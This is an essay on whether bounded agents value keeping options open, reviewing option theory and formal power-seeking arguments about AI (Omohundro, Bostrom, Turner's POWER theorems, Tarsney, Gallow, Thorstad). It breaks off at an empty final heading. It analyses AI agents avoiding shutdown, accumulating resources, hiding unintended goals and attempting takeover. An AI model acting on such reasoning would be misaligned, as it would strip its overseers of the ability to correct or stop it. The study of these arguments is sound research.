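# Do bounded agents value keeping options open as power-seeking arguments assume?

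## What an option is and why free options never hurt an ideal agent

An option is the ability, but not the obligation, to take some action later. A traveller with a refundable ticket has the option to cancel, and a firm that owns an undeveloped site has the option to build on it. Economists have studied the value of options for about fifty years, mostly in investment theory and environmental economics. Some researchers now expect advanced AI systems to seek power whatever their goals. As Tarsney (2025) recounts in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, they count keeping options open among the things that are useful for almost any goal. Real AI systems have limited time, money and computation, so the forecast depends on whether open options are worth what a system would have to give up for them.

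In business, an option over a physical or commercial investment, rather than a share or bond, is usually called a real option. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options*, a study of firms entering new industries, defines it as the right, but not the obligation, to defer, grow, contract or abandon an investment at a cost fixed in advance. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares a firm that could build a factory to the holder of a call option on a share, who may buy the share at a set price but won't if it is worth less.

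Keeping options open would matter little if agents could undo every action. An action is irreversible when undoing it is impossible or very costly. Pindyck's standard example is a steel plant. It can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, other steel companies will not pay much for it either, and the owner cannot recover most of the money spent on it. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. Office computers and company cars are useful in any industry, but they resell for well below their purchase price even when new. Similarly, a firm cannot easily recover what it spent on recruiting and training staff.

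### A bet and a tip

To value an option, decision theorists need to measure how well an agent expects to do. They give each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good the agent considers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Here, an ideal agent is one that always picks the action with the highest expected utility and works out which one that is without effort.

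Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives the example of a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. The bet pays $1 if the horse wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. The bettor cares only about the money and can listen to a tipster before deciding whether to bet. Suppose, for illustration, that the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse has an 80% chance of winning after a favourable forecast and a 30% chance after an unfavourable one.

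| Forecast | Probability | Chance of a win | Expected gain from betting | Expected gain from not betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 50% | 80% | +$0.60 | $0 |
| Loss | 50% | 30% | −$0.40 | $0 |
| Average | | 55% | +$0.10 | $0 |

A bettor who has to commit now should bet, and expects to gain 10 cents. A bettor who can wait for the forecast will bet after good news and stay out after bad news, and expects to gain 30 cents (half of 60 cents plus half of nothing). The 20-cent difference is the option value, which is how much better an agent expects to do by being able to choose later than by committing now, before subtracting whatever it gives up to keep the choice.

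With different numbers, the option value can be zero. If the horse's chances were 70% after a good forecast and 60% after a bad one, the bettor would bet either way, so choosing now and choosing later would each be worth 30 cents. But no choice of numbers can make choosing later worth less than choosing now.

### Why free options and free news cannot hurt

Two results support the common intuition that options are good. The simpler one concerns an ideal agent that gains a free extra action. If the new action has a higher expected utility than all the others, the agent takes it and does better. Otherwise, the agent ignores it and does as well as before. In Tarsney's version, the options are lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes), and adding lotteries to a set never lowers the highest expected utility in the set.

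Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people choosing among menus from which they would later pick one item. He defined preference for flexibility as finding a menu at least as good as any part of it. He also allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. This makes sense for a diner who does not yet know what they will feel like eating, though a diner who already knows they will order the steak gains nothing from adding the fish menu to the steak menu. Kreps proved that people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes.

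So a longer menu is valuable mainly when the agent expects to learn more before it chooses. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) presents a theory relating the value of flexibility to the amount of information the agent expects to receive.

The other result, about that information, is that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it acts. This is now called Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence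 to one based on less, if both are correct relative to the evidence they use.

The proof is already visible in the table. Let the agent have actions numbered *j*, and let the observation have possible results numbered *k*. Write *f(j, k)* for the probability of result *k* multiplied by the expected utility of action *j* given that result. An agent that chooses now must pick one column and live with its total. An agent that looks first may pick the best entry in every row. Good's theorem is the inequality

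Σₖ maxⱼ *f(j, k)* ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f(j, k)*

and it holds because the best entry in each row is at least as large as the entry in whichever column the agent would have fixed. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow offer a political analogy. A government that wants to maximise total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or it can give each state the regime that works best there, and the patchwork cannot come out lower because the uniform regime is still available in every state.

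Tarsney treats the theorem as an instance of the point about extra alternatives. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so it keeps every strategy it had before and gains some new ones, such as betting only if the forecast is good.

Both proofs need the assumption "free" at a specific step. In the proof about extra alternatives, an agent that rejects the new option must end up where it would have been without the offer, so holding or considering that option must not use any resources or make the other options worse. In the proof about information, the same payoffs must appear on both sides of the inequality, and a fee lowers the left side by that amount. The bettor should pay the tipster 5 cents but refuse to pay 25, because at that price listening leaves an expected gain of 5 cents, compared with 10 for betting without the tip. Ahmed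 and Salow state explicitly that "free" means requiring no money, time or lost opportunity.

The news must also not change how much the actions themselves are worth, and sometimes it does. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a plot summary. The summary is free, but reading it removes the reason to pick the novel. In a case from Ahmed and Salow, someone glances at an unmarked clock face with sixty possible hand positions and can only narrow the hand down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is really at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Offered bets on odd and even that each cost 60 cents and pay $1, this person will sensibly refuse both before looking but will reliably buy the losing one afterwards. This case is a weaker counterexample to Good's theorem than the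 crime novel, because it depends on the disputed idea that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is.

Schwarz points to another assumption. The agent that looks first must be sure that its later self will update its beliefs properly and then choose well by the agent's present standards. An agent that doubts this has a reason to want fewer choices.

### Agents that pay to think

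So far, we have assumed an agent that compares its alternatives instantly. The economist Herbert Simon thought this described nobody well. In a draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* for the RAND Corporation, Simon (1953) set out to describe how organisms with limited computational ability choose. In the version published in 1955, he wrote that the classical theory requires the agent to attach a definite payoff to every outcome and rank all the payoffs consistently, and that he saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity.

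Simon's alternative was an agent that looks for a good enough outcome and stops when it finds one. For example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it, which is reasonable if offers arrive one at a time and each lapses before the next. This can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that sixteen further moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but in the two cases he tried, a search for clearly winning positions left fewer than a hundred continuations worth examining.

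A later school of psychologists turned this into an optimisation problem. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, rate a way of deciding by the expected utility of its result minus the expected utility lost by spending time and mental resources on it. Time spent on one decision is lost to others, and the world keeps changing while the agent deliberates, so a quick rough method can beat a slow exact one. Solving this problem afresh at every choice would itself take a lot of thought, so Lieder and Griffiths expect evolution and learning to have already supplied most of the shortcuts.

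A bounded agent has limited time, money, attention or computation, so thinking and waiting use up resources it could put to other uses. It may still be intelligent and well designed, and may be making the best possible use of what it has. Even a very capable machine is bounded if its computing time could go to something else.

### What a real option can cost

The most obvious cost of an option is its holding cost, which is whatever the agent must spend or give up to keep the option open. For example, the owner of an empty building site pays property tax and perhaps a guard, and collects no rent.

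Delay is strictly part of holding cost, but it deserves separate treatment because it involves no explicit payment. Pindyck describes a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Pindyck values the flexibility at the difference, $86, which is net of the cost of delay. If the firm could learn next year's price today, it would build at once if the price were going to rise and not at all if it were going to fall, and its position would be worth $400. The option is therefore worth $100 before costs, and the year of waiting reduces that by about $14.

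Deliberation cost is the time, attention or computation spent comparing the available options. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a larger menu takes more deliberation and that it is not irrational to want to choose from a curated list. Deliberation cost can grow with the number of options even when each one is free to hold.

An open option can also expose its holder to temptation or to rivals. A smoker who is trying to quit but keeps a packet in the drawer has one more option than a smoker who threw it away, and may well do worse. Good's proof assumes that the later self will choose well, but the smoker's later self may not. A firm that waits for better news may find that a competitor has already entered a market with room for only one. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, showed in a model of investment that the threat of a rival investing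 first shrinks option value and can eliminate it. Gallow adds that people with visibly more options than their neighbours may provoke resentment and competition, which can harm them even if they never use those options.

### Useful, chosen, and worth a high price

When options aren't free, we need to distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that options are useful to have, that agents will choose to keep them, and, most demanding, that agents will give up a lot to keep them. The bettor's tip is useful because it adds 20 cents to the expected gain. Whether the bettor will buy it depends on the fee, and no bettor with those beliefs will pay more than 20 cents, even if they strongly agree that information is valuable.

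Good's theorem and the simpler result about extra alternatives show that options are useful only when they are free, and even then the agent may be indifferent to having them. Tarsney concludes that an agent that strictly prefers the position with more options will accept a small enough risk to reach it. How small the risk must be depends on what the agent wants and what else it could do.

Philosophers who doubt the power-seeking argument about AI have drawn similar distinctions. Gallow separates the thesis that power or resources would be valuable to an agent from the thesis that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same distinction and identifies a third thesis, that agents would pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. This third thesis requires more than a willingness to give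 up a lot for open options, but it does require that willingness, because an agent that will give up only a little for more options will not go that far to get them.

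## Why almost any goal is said to favour open options

Agents with very different goals often need the same things to achieve them. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own a yacht both need money and need to stay alive. Philosophers call a goal final if an agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it only as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. If keeping options open is one of those means, we can predict some of an AI system's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

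### The chess robot and the paperclips

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", including self-protection and acquiring resources. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so designers can remove one only if they know about it.

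Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot does not value its own survival, but it cannot play chess if it is unplugged. Being unplugged is therefore a very bad outcome given its goal, and the robot will try to prevent it. Omohundro similarly argued that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess.

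This assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro expected it to, because inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up anywhere better by their own standards. He thought an AI system able to rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them, if doing so did not take too many resources, until it behaved like an ideal agent that maximises expected utility.

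The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure about that step. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he noted that agents who do not expect to meet anyone able to exploit their inconsistencies lose little by keeping them and save some mental effort. But he accepted the broader argument and split it into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we cannot assume that a very intelligent machine will have the same goals as wise people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

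Most items on the list are ways to have more options, though open options aren't listed by name. An agent can do many more things if it survives and has money and good technology. Tarsney suggests that many, if not all, of the proposed convergent goals are forms of power-seeking.

Bostrom applied the argument even to an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. An agent that maximises expected utility can never be quite certain that it has made 32 good paperclips, so it can use extra resources to keep checking. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent carries on as long as it has nothing better to do. A sufficiently advanced agent could also get resources with very little effort, because a single self-copying space probe could eventually colonise much of the universe. Impatience would not stop the expansion, because an agent that cares little about gains in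 100 million years also cares little about losses that far away.

Bostrom's prediction of unlimited expansion is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with technology that makes resources easy to gather. He recognised that agents without such technology may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and that an agent that arrives late among strong competitors may find nothing left to take. Knowledge and intelligence can also use more resources than they bring in. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

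### Turning power into a number

These arguments don't establish how many goals favour keeping options open, or by how much. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the first formal theory of this tendency. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by giving them numerical rewards.

A Markov decision process describes a world as a set of states. In each state the agent can take certain actions, and the current state and chosen action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

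The discount rate, γ, measures patience. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ times its full value, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards. At γ = 1 that total can be infinite, so Turner and colleagues compare policies by their long-run average reward, which temporary rewards don't affect.

Their main example is a small map of states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical paper, describes a version in which an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. We can picture the agent as a robot in a hallway, and each room as having two corners. In the right room, the robot can stay in either corner forever. In the left room, it can stay in only one corner and has to step back immediately if it visits the other. If the robot shuts down, it stays shut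 down.

Turner and colleagues then defined POWER, which measures how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. In symbols,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions *R* of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V\**(*s*) is the highest total of discounted rewards available from state *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction rescales the total so that an agent receiving the same reward *r* at every later step has a score of *r*.

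Suppose we know nothing about the robot's goal and draw the reward of each state at random between 0 and 1. A shut-down robot receives the same random reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. A robot in the right room can choose the better of two corners and stay there, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. In the left room, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because a robot that prefers the awkward corner can be there only every other step.

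| Where the robot is | What it can do forever | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay shut down | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room, in the corner where it can stay | Stay there or alternate | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Right room, in either corner | Stay in either corner | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first extra option adds the most. If a very patient agent can reach *k* lasting states in one step, all with independent random rewards, its POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1). Going from one such state to two raises POWER by 0.17, but going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 0.01.

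POWER also differs from the option value of the racehorse tip. The bettor doesn't know whether the horse will win and gains by learning more before choosing. The robot knows from the start which corner it wants, and only the people trying to predict its behaviour are uncertain. A robot that wants one particular corner gains nothing from access to the other, however high its POWER. So to predict what robots will do, Turner and colleagues also had to show which actions are best for most goals.

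### Counting the goals that favour more options

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. They count one action as better than another for most reward functions if, whichever function they start from, it is the better action under at least as many shuffled versions as the other. This allows ties, though the theorems also include conditions that rule out a tie for every starting function.

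Going right is strictly better than going left under at least as many reward functions as the reverse. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of each state on the left with those of the matching state on the right makes right strictly better, because the robot can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right. Right may also be better under additional reward functions that favour staying in the corner, since the robot can't stay in the matching state on the left.

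Proposition 6.9 generalises this reasoning and holds at any level of patience. It applies when the futures possible after one action include a copy of every future possible after another, made by swapping pairs of states. The first action then tends to lead to higher POWER if the second never leads back to the starting state. The first also tends to be optimal if the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one, in the starting state. Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have symmetries this exact.

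Theorem 6.13 applies more widely but only covers agents that maximise long-run average reward. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so the theorem considers only the loops of states that an agent could repeat forever, including staying in one place. Suppose that one set of loops contains a copy of another, and that neither set shares any states with the other loops that could be best for some goal. Then, for most reward functions, the best policies tend to end up in the larger set. So they tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent can stay forever when other such states are available. Shutdown is such a state, and because an agent can never leave it, an agent that will end up elsewhere must avoid it entirely.

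Suppose the robot in the hallway cares only about its long-run average reward, and all rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The right room is then best for about 47% of goals, the left room for 29% and shutdown for 24%. The robot avoids shutdown for about three goals in four, but neither room is best for more than half of all goals. "Most" in the theorems compares two sets of options and does not mean that one action is best for more goals than all the others combined.

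In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches it. Turner and colleagues consider a position where going left means immediate death. They keep the game's rules but replace its score with arbitrary reward functions over states. Death leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

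An option can have more POWER and still be worse for most goals, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. One route leads directly to a place where the agent can reach two lasting states. The other leads to a junction where it can reach those two and a third state. With random rewards and a very patient agent, the junction has the higher POWER, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But the direct route is better for two-thirds of goals, because the junction only delays the agent unless it wants the third state.

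Turner and colleagues infer from their results that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that they give no extended argument for the move from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Gallow and Thorstad think the argument establishes much less than its supporters suppose, and Turner later had doubts about it.

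### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems with superhuman skills rarely find optimal policies in complex environments. They give the example of a lottery. Some policy would make you pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win. They therefore suggest measuring a bounded agent's POWER using the best policy it knows about, rather than the best one that exists.

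This can change which direction offers more power. In another of their examples, two final states lie to the left and three to the right, but two of the three on the right are almost impossible to find, because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, but an agent that has explored for any realistic length of time has more on the left, where it knows how to reach both outcomes. The exploring agent's POWER in the starting state also grows as it learns. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, that POWER is 1/2 when the agent acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach three of the outcomes and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

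Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimal choice. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its goal parameters can move its choice from the first set to the second. For example, an agent that chooses an apple over a cherry would choose the cherry if their utilities were swapped. Formally, there must be a single swap that makes the procedure favour the second set in every case where it favoured the first.

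Suppose that for every setting of the goal that leads to the first set, *n* different swaps give *n* new settings that lead to the second, with no overlap between them. Then at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. For an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility, if the second set has 500 times as many available outcomes as the first, at least 500 times as many settings favour it. The 2019 theorems are the special case of optimal agents and a single swap.

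Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man in which the outcome is death, a cherry or an apple. A goal gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals. Each row of the table below covers two goals, because swapping the fruits' utilities doesn't affect survival. The maximiser picks the best outcome and the minimiser picks the worst. The noisy chooser ("Boltzmann-rational") picks each outcome with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility, so it is more likely to pick outcomes with higher utility. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3, like Simon's house seller, who accepts any good enough price.

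| Utility of death | Utilities of the fruits | Maximiser survives | Noisy chooser survives | Satisficer survives | Minimiser survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 100% | almost 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 100% |

The maximiser, the noisy chooser and even the minimiser, which tries to do as badly as possible, favour survival for four of the six goals because two of the three outcomes require staying alive. The satisficer's tendency is weaker. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that two-thirds of goals favour survival for every type of agent, but by their own numbers the satisficer strictly favours survival for only two goals and is equally likely to live or die for the other four. This is still consistent with their theorem, because no goal makes the satisficer more likely to die than to live.

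Some procedures are not retargetable. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, which they call "stubborn", always picks death, whatever its goal parameters are. Whether a random agent has the tendency depends on what it randomises over. An agent that picks a final outcome at random and then heads for it will usually need to survive, but an agent that moves at random at every step may not get far.

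The argument also applies to some systems that learn by trial and error. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores the rooms of a temple and collects items. Turner and Tadepalli consider an algorithm that can explore a few rooms beyond the first. If rewarding keys more than swords trains an agent that stays in the first room, swapping the two rewards trains one that leaves to find a sword. But DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items can make it leave.

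Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods are more retargetable, because people want methods that can train a system for many different tasks. On their view, the weak reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were safe because they could not learn complicated ways of staying switched on. They accepted that the results are not worrying for an AI whose aims match human interests. They were also less concerned about cases where changing the goal changes only an agent's next action, not the final outcome.

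This is the main reason supporters of the argument expect it to apply to bounded agents. A noisy or easily satisfied agent can also tend to keep options open, even if it never finds the best policy. But the agents in the fruit table pick from a complete list of outcomes, and they can hold and compare options without using any resources. Whether the theorems still hold when this takes resources is a separate question.

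Designers don't choose goals at random, either. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for the effect of training. They start from the fact that many goals can fit the same training record. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The agent could have learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

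Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a random goal from those that fit its training. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting makes carrying on better. Neither state appeared in training, so the altered goal fits its training just as well. If *n* revisitable states allow this swap, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine such states.

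How many states qualify depends on how patient the agent is, because the discounted number of visits to a state must be greater than one. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for instance, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if it is 20 steps away but not if it is 25.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge. It assumes that no state from training can be reached from the new situation, although a real system will usually encounter much that is familiar. It also assumes that no reward is negative, so continuing to exist is never worse than receiving no reward. Finally, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, while it can collect other rewards repeatedly. Turner and colleagues' model is more favourable to shutdown in this respect, because a shut-down agent keeps receiving its reward.

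### Power as a wider set of lotteries

Tarsney objects that these theorems make specific assumptions about goals and environments, especially that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards over time. His version covers any finite sequence of choices and chance events that ends in a final outcome, and assumes the agent maximises expected utility. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery over outcomes. The more lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has.

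Tarsney gives the agent a random goal to represent ignorance about what it wants. The process that generates the goal must treat all outcomes alike and exclude only indifference between all outcomes. He then compares two positions in four ways.

| Proposition | How the first position offers more | What an agent with a random goal does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It includes all the second position's lotteries, and more | Chooses the first more often than not |
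| 2 | The second position's lotteries lie strictly inside its set, with room in every direction | Chooses the first with probability 1 |
| 3 | It includes all the second position's lotteries after relabelling outcomes, and more | Is at least as likely to choose the first as the second |
| 4 | After relabelling outcomes, the second position's lotteries lie strictly inside its set | Chooses the first more often than not |

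Proposition 1 covers survival, if we assume that a living agent could always do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. In Proposition 2, the larger set contains every lottery close to the best one in the smaller set, so the agent can improve on that lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Extra money or computing power might enlarge the set in this way if it made success more likely at anything the agent tried, although Tarsney admits that this idealises how resources work.

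Relabelling weakens the result. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over A, B and C, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with the chances of A and B swapped. Agents that prefer A to B go up and agents that prefer B to A go down, so the extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely. Proposition 3 can therefore establish only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more lotteries.

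Any agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it. In the situation covered by Proposition 2, an agent with a random goal has that preference with probability 1. How much risk it will accept depends on how much more the powerful position is worth to it. Suppose that the more powerful position is worth 0.8 to the agent, the less powerful one is worth 0.7, and a failed attempt to gain power is worth 0. The agent will accept a risk of failure of up to 12.5%. If the less powerful position is worth 0.79, it will accept only 1.25%. Under Proposition 1, some agents gain nothing from the additional lotteries and will not accept any risk.

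Tarsney also thinks that real choices rarely fit the first two propositions, because almost every action closes off some option that another would leave open. Proposition 5 shows that we can't solve this with a single score for power, because no such score always predicts which position an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any outcome and then face equal chances of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the probability of any outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position by eliminating the bad outcome, and about 0.92 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, gets about 0.11 in the first position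 and 0.25 in the second by raising the chance of the good outcome. Which position gives more useful power depends on what kinds of goals agents tend to have. We can compute POWER for every state, but only once we have specified how likely each reward function is.

Seeking power also does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's gain in power must be at least partly another's loss. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

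The problem of ranking positions matters least when an agent could gain the power to bring about nearly any outcome. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal. Certainty is unrealistic, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive. If the best outcome is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, an agent whose expected utility is otherwise 0.2 will accept up to an 80% risk of failure to try to gain absolute power.

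An agent that already expects 0.9 will accept no more than 10%. Tarsney therefore adds that even near-absolute power may not tempt agents that are doing well without it, or that would lose a great deal by pursuing it. If future AI systems have many strong competitors, seeking power will usually be risky and will close off other desirable options, such as a quiet private life. He concludes that instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use in predicting how they will behave.

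## The objection that useful is not the same as pursued

Most people could do more of what they want with a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires. Gallow gives himself as an example. The money would help him, but he values it less than the time it would take to make, and he might well fail. He thinks Bostrom overlooks this when he infers what agents will pursue from what is useful to them. Whether it is rational to pursue something also depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely the agent is to succeed and what else the agent could do.

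This objection concerns what an agent must give up to gain power. Philosophers have also objected to the way the argument counts goals. They say that even if gaining power required no sacrifice, facts about most possible goals might be weak evidence about the AI systems people build.

### The price of getting power

People often say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to acquire computing power. Gallow points out that this can mean either that having the computing power would help the system or that trying to get it would be worthwhile. It is easier to show that the computing power would help, but that doesn't tell us what the system will do. For instance, if its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the milk.

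Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources more easily, so it would be more willing to pursue them. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. If we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis implies, we can't assume that the drawbacks of acquiring resources shrink as intelligence rises. His answer is more convincing for some drawbacks than for others. An agent that loves calculating digits of π may resent every hour spent on anything else, however intelligent it is. But a more capable agent will usually need fewer hours to acquire resources and fail less often, whatever it wants.

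Gallow also thinks that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that superintelligent robots will collect those. Tarsney responds that a simple result can still be informative. Good's theorem about free information is worth knowing even though information is almost never free. His own definition of power doesn't depend on what the agent wants, and under his strongest condition an agent with a random goal will almost certainly give something up for more power, though it might not for a candle. This reply supports the claim that agents will make some sacrifice for power, but doesn't establish how large a sacrifice they will make.

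Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether extreme amounts of resources would be useful in the relevant sense. He accepts that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, but thinks the argument then needs an account of what promoting a goal involves. He argues that neither accounts based on probability nor accounts based on fit support the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. He also notes that philosophers have drawn much happier conclusions from similar reasoning. On one reading, Kant argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have a reason to want a world where people help each other.

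In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad illustrates his three theses by comparing them with people's attitudes to money and power.

| Thesis | What it claims | Thorstad's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Some things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals | Money would help him achieve many of his goals |
| Goal pursuit | Many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things | He hopes to receive his salary every month |
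| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Very few people seek total control over everyone else |

Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, if an agent has several goals, any damage that pursuing power does to its other goals counts against pursuing it. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about paperclips, because it has no other goals to damage.

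Supporters of the argument expect AI systems to lack such scruples, because training does not reliably give a system the goals its designers intended. Thorstad agrees that trained systems will probably have some unintended goals. But a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about disempowering humanity, or cares so much about something else that it would do so anyway.

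Thorstad doubts that capable language models will go so badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of what such a system would do given the opportunity. Thorstad accepts that systems with unintended goals may have reasons to hide them.

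People who take the risk more seriously have tried to account for these costs. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on when an AI system would rationally attempt a takeover, considers the system's ability to plan, the structure of its goals and its overall incentives. A commenter on the essay guesses that AI systems would value their best benign alternatives to takeover at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours.

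If that guess is right, the drawbacks of seeking power will deter very little. Tarsney's calculations imply that an agent that expects almost nothing from behaving well will accept almost any risk for a chance at absolute power. But an agent that only wants to deliver milk can get nearly everything it wants by going to the shop. The commenter's reply works for agents with large ambitions that conflict with ours, which is a narrower group than agents with almost any goal.

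### Desires drawn at random

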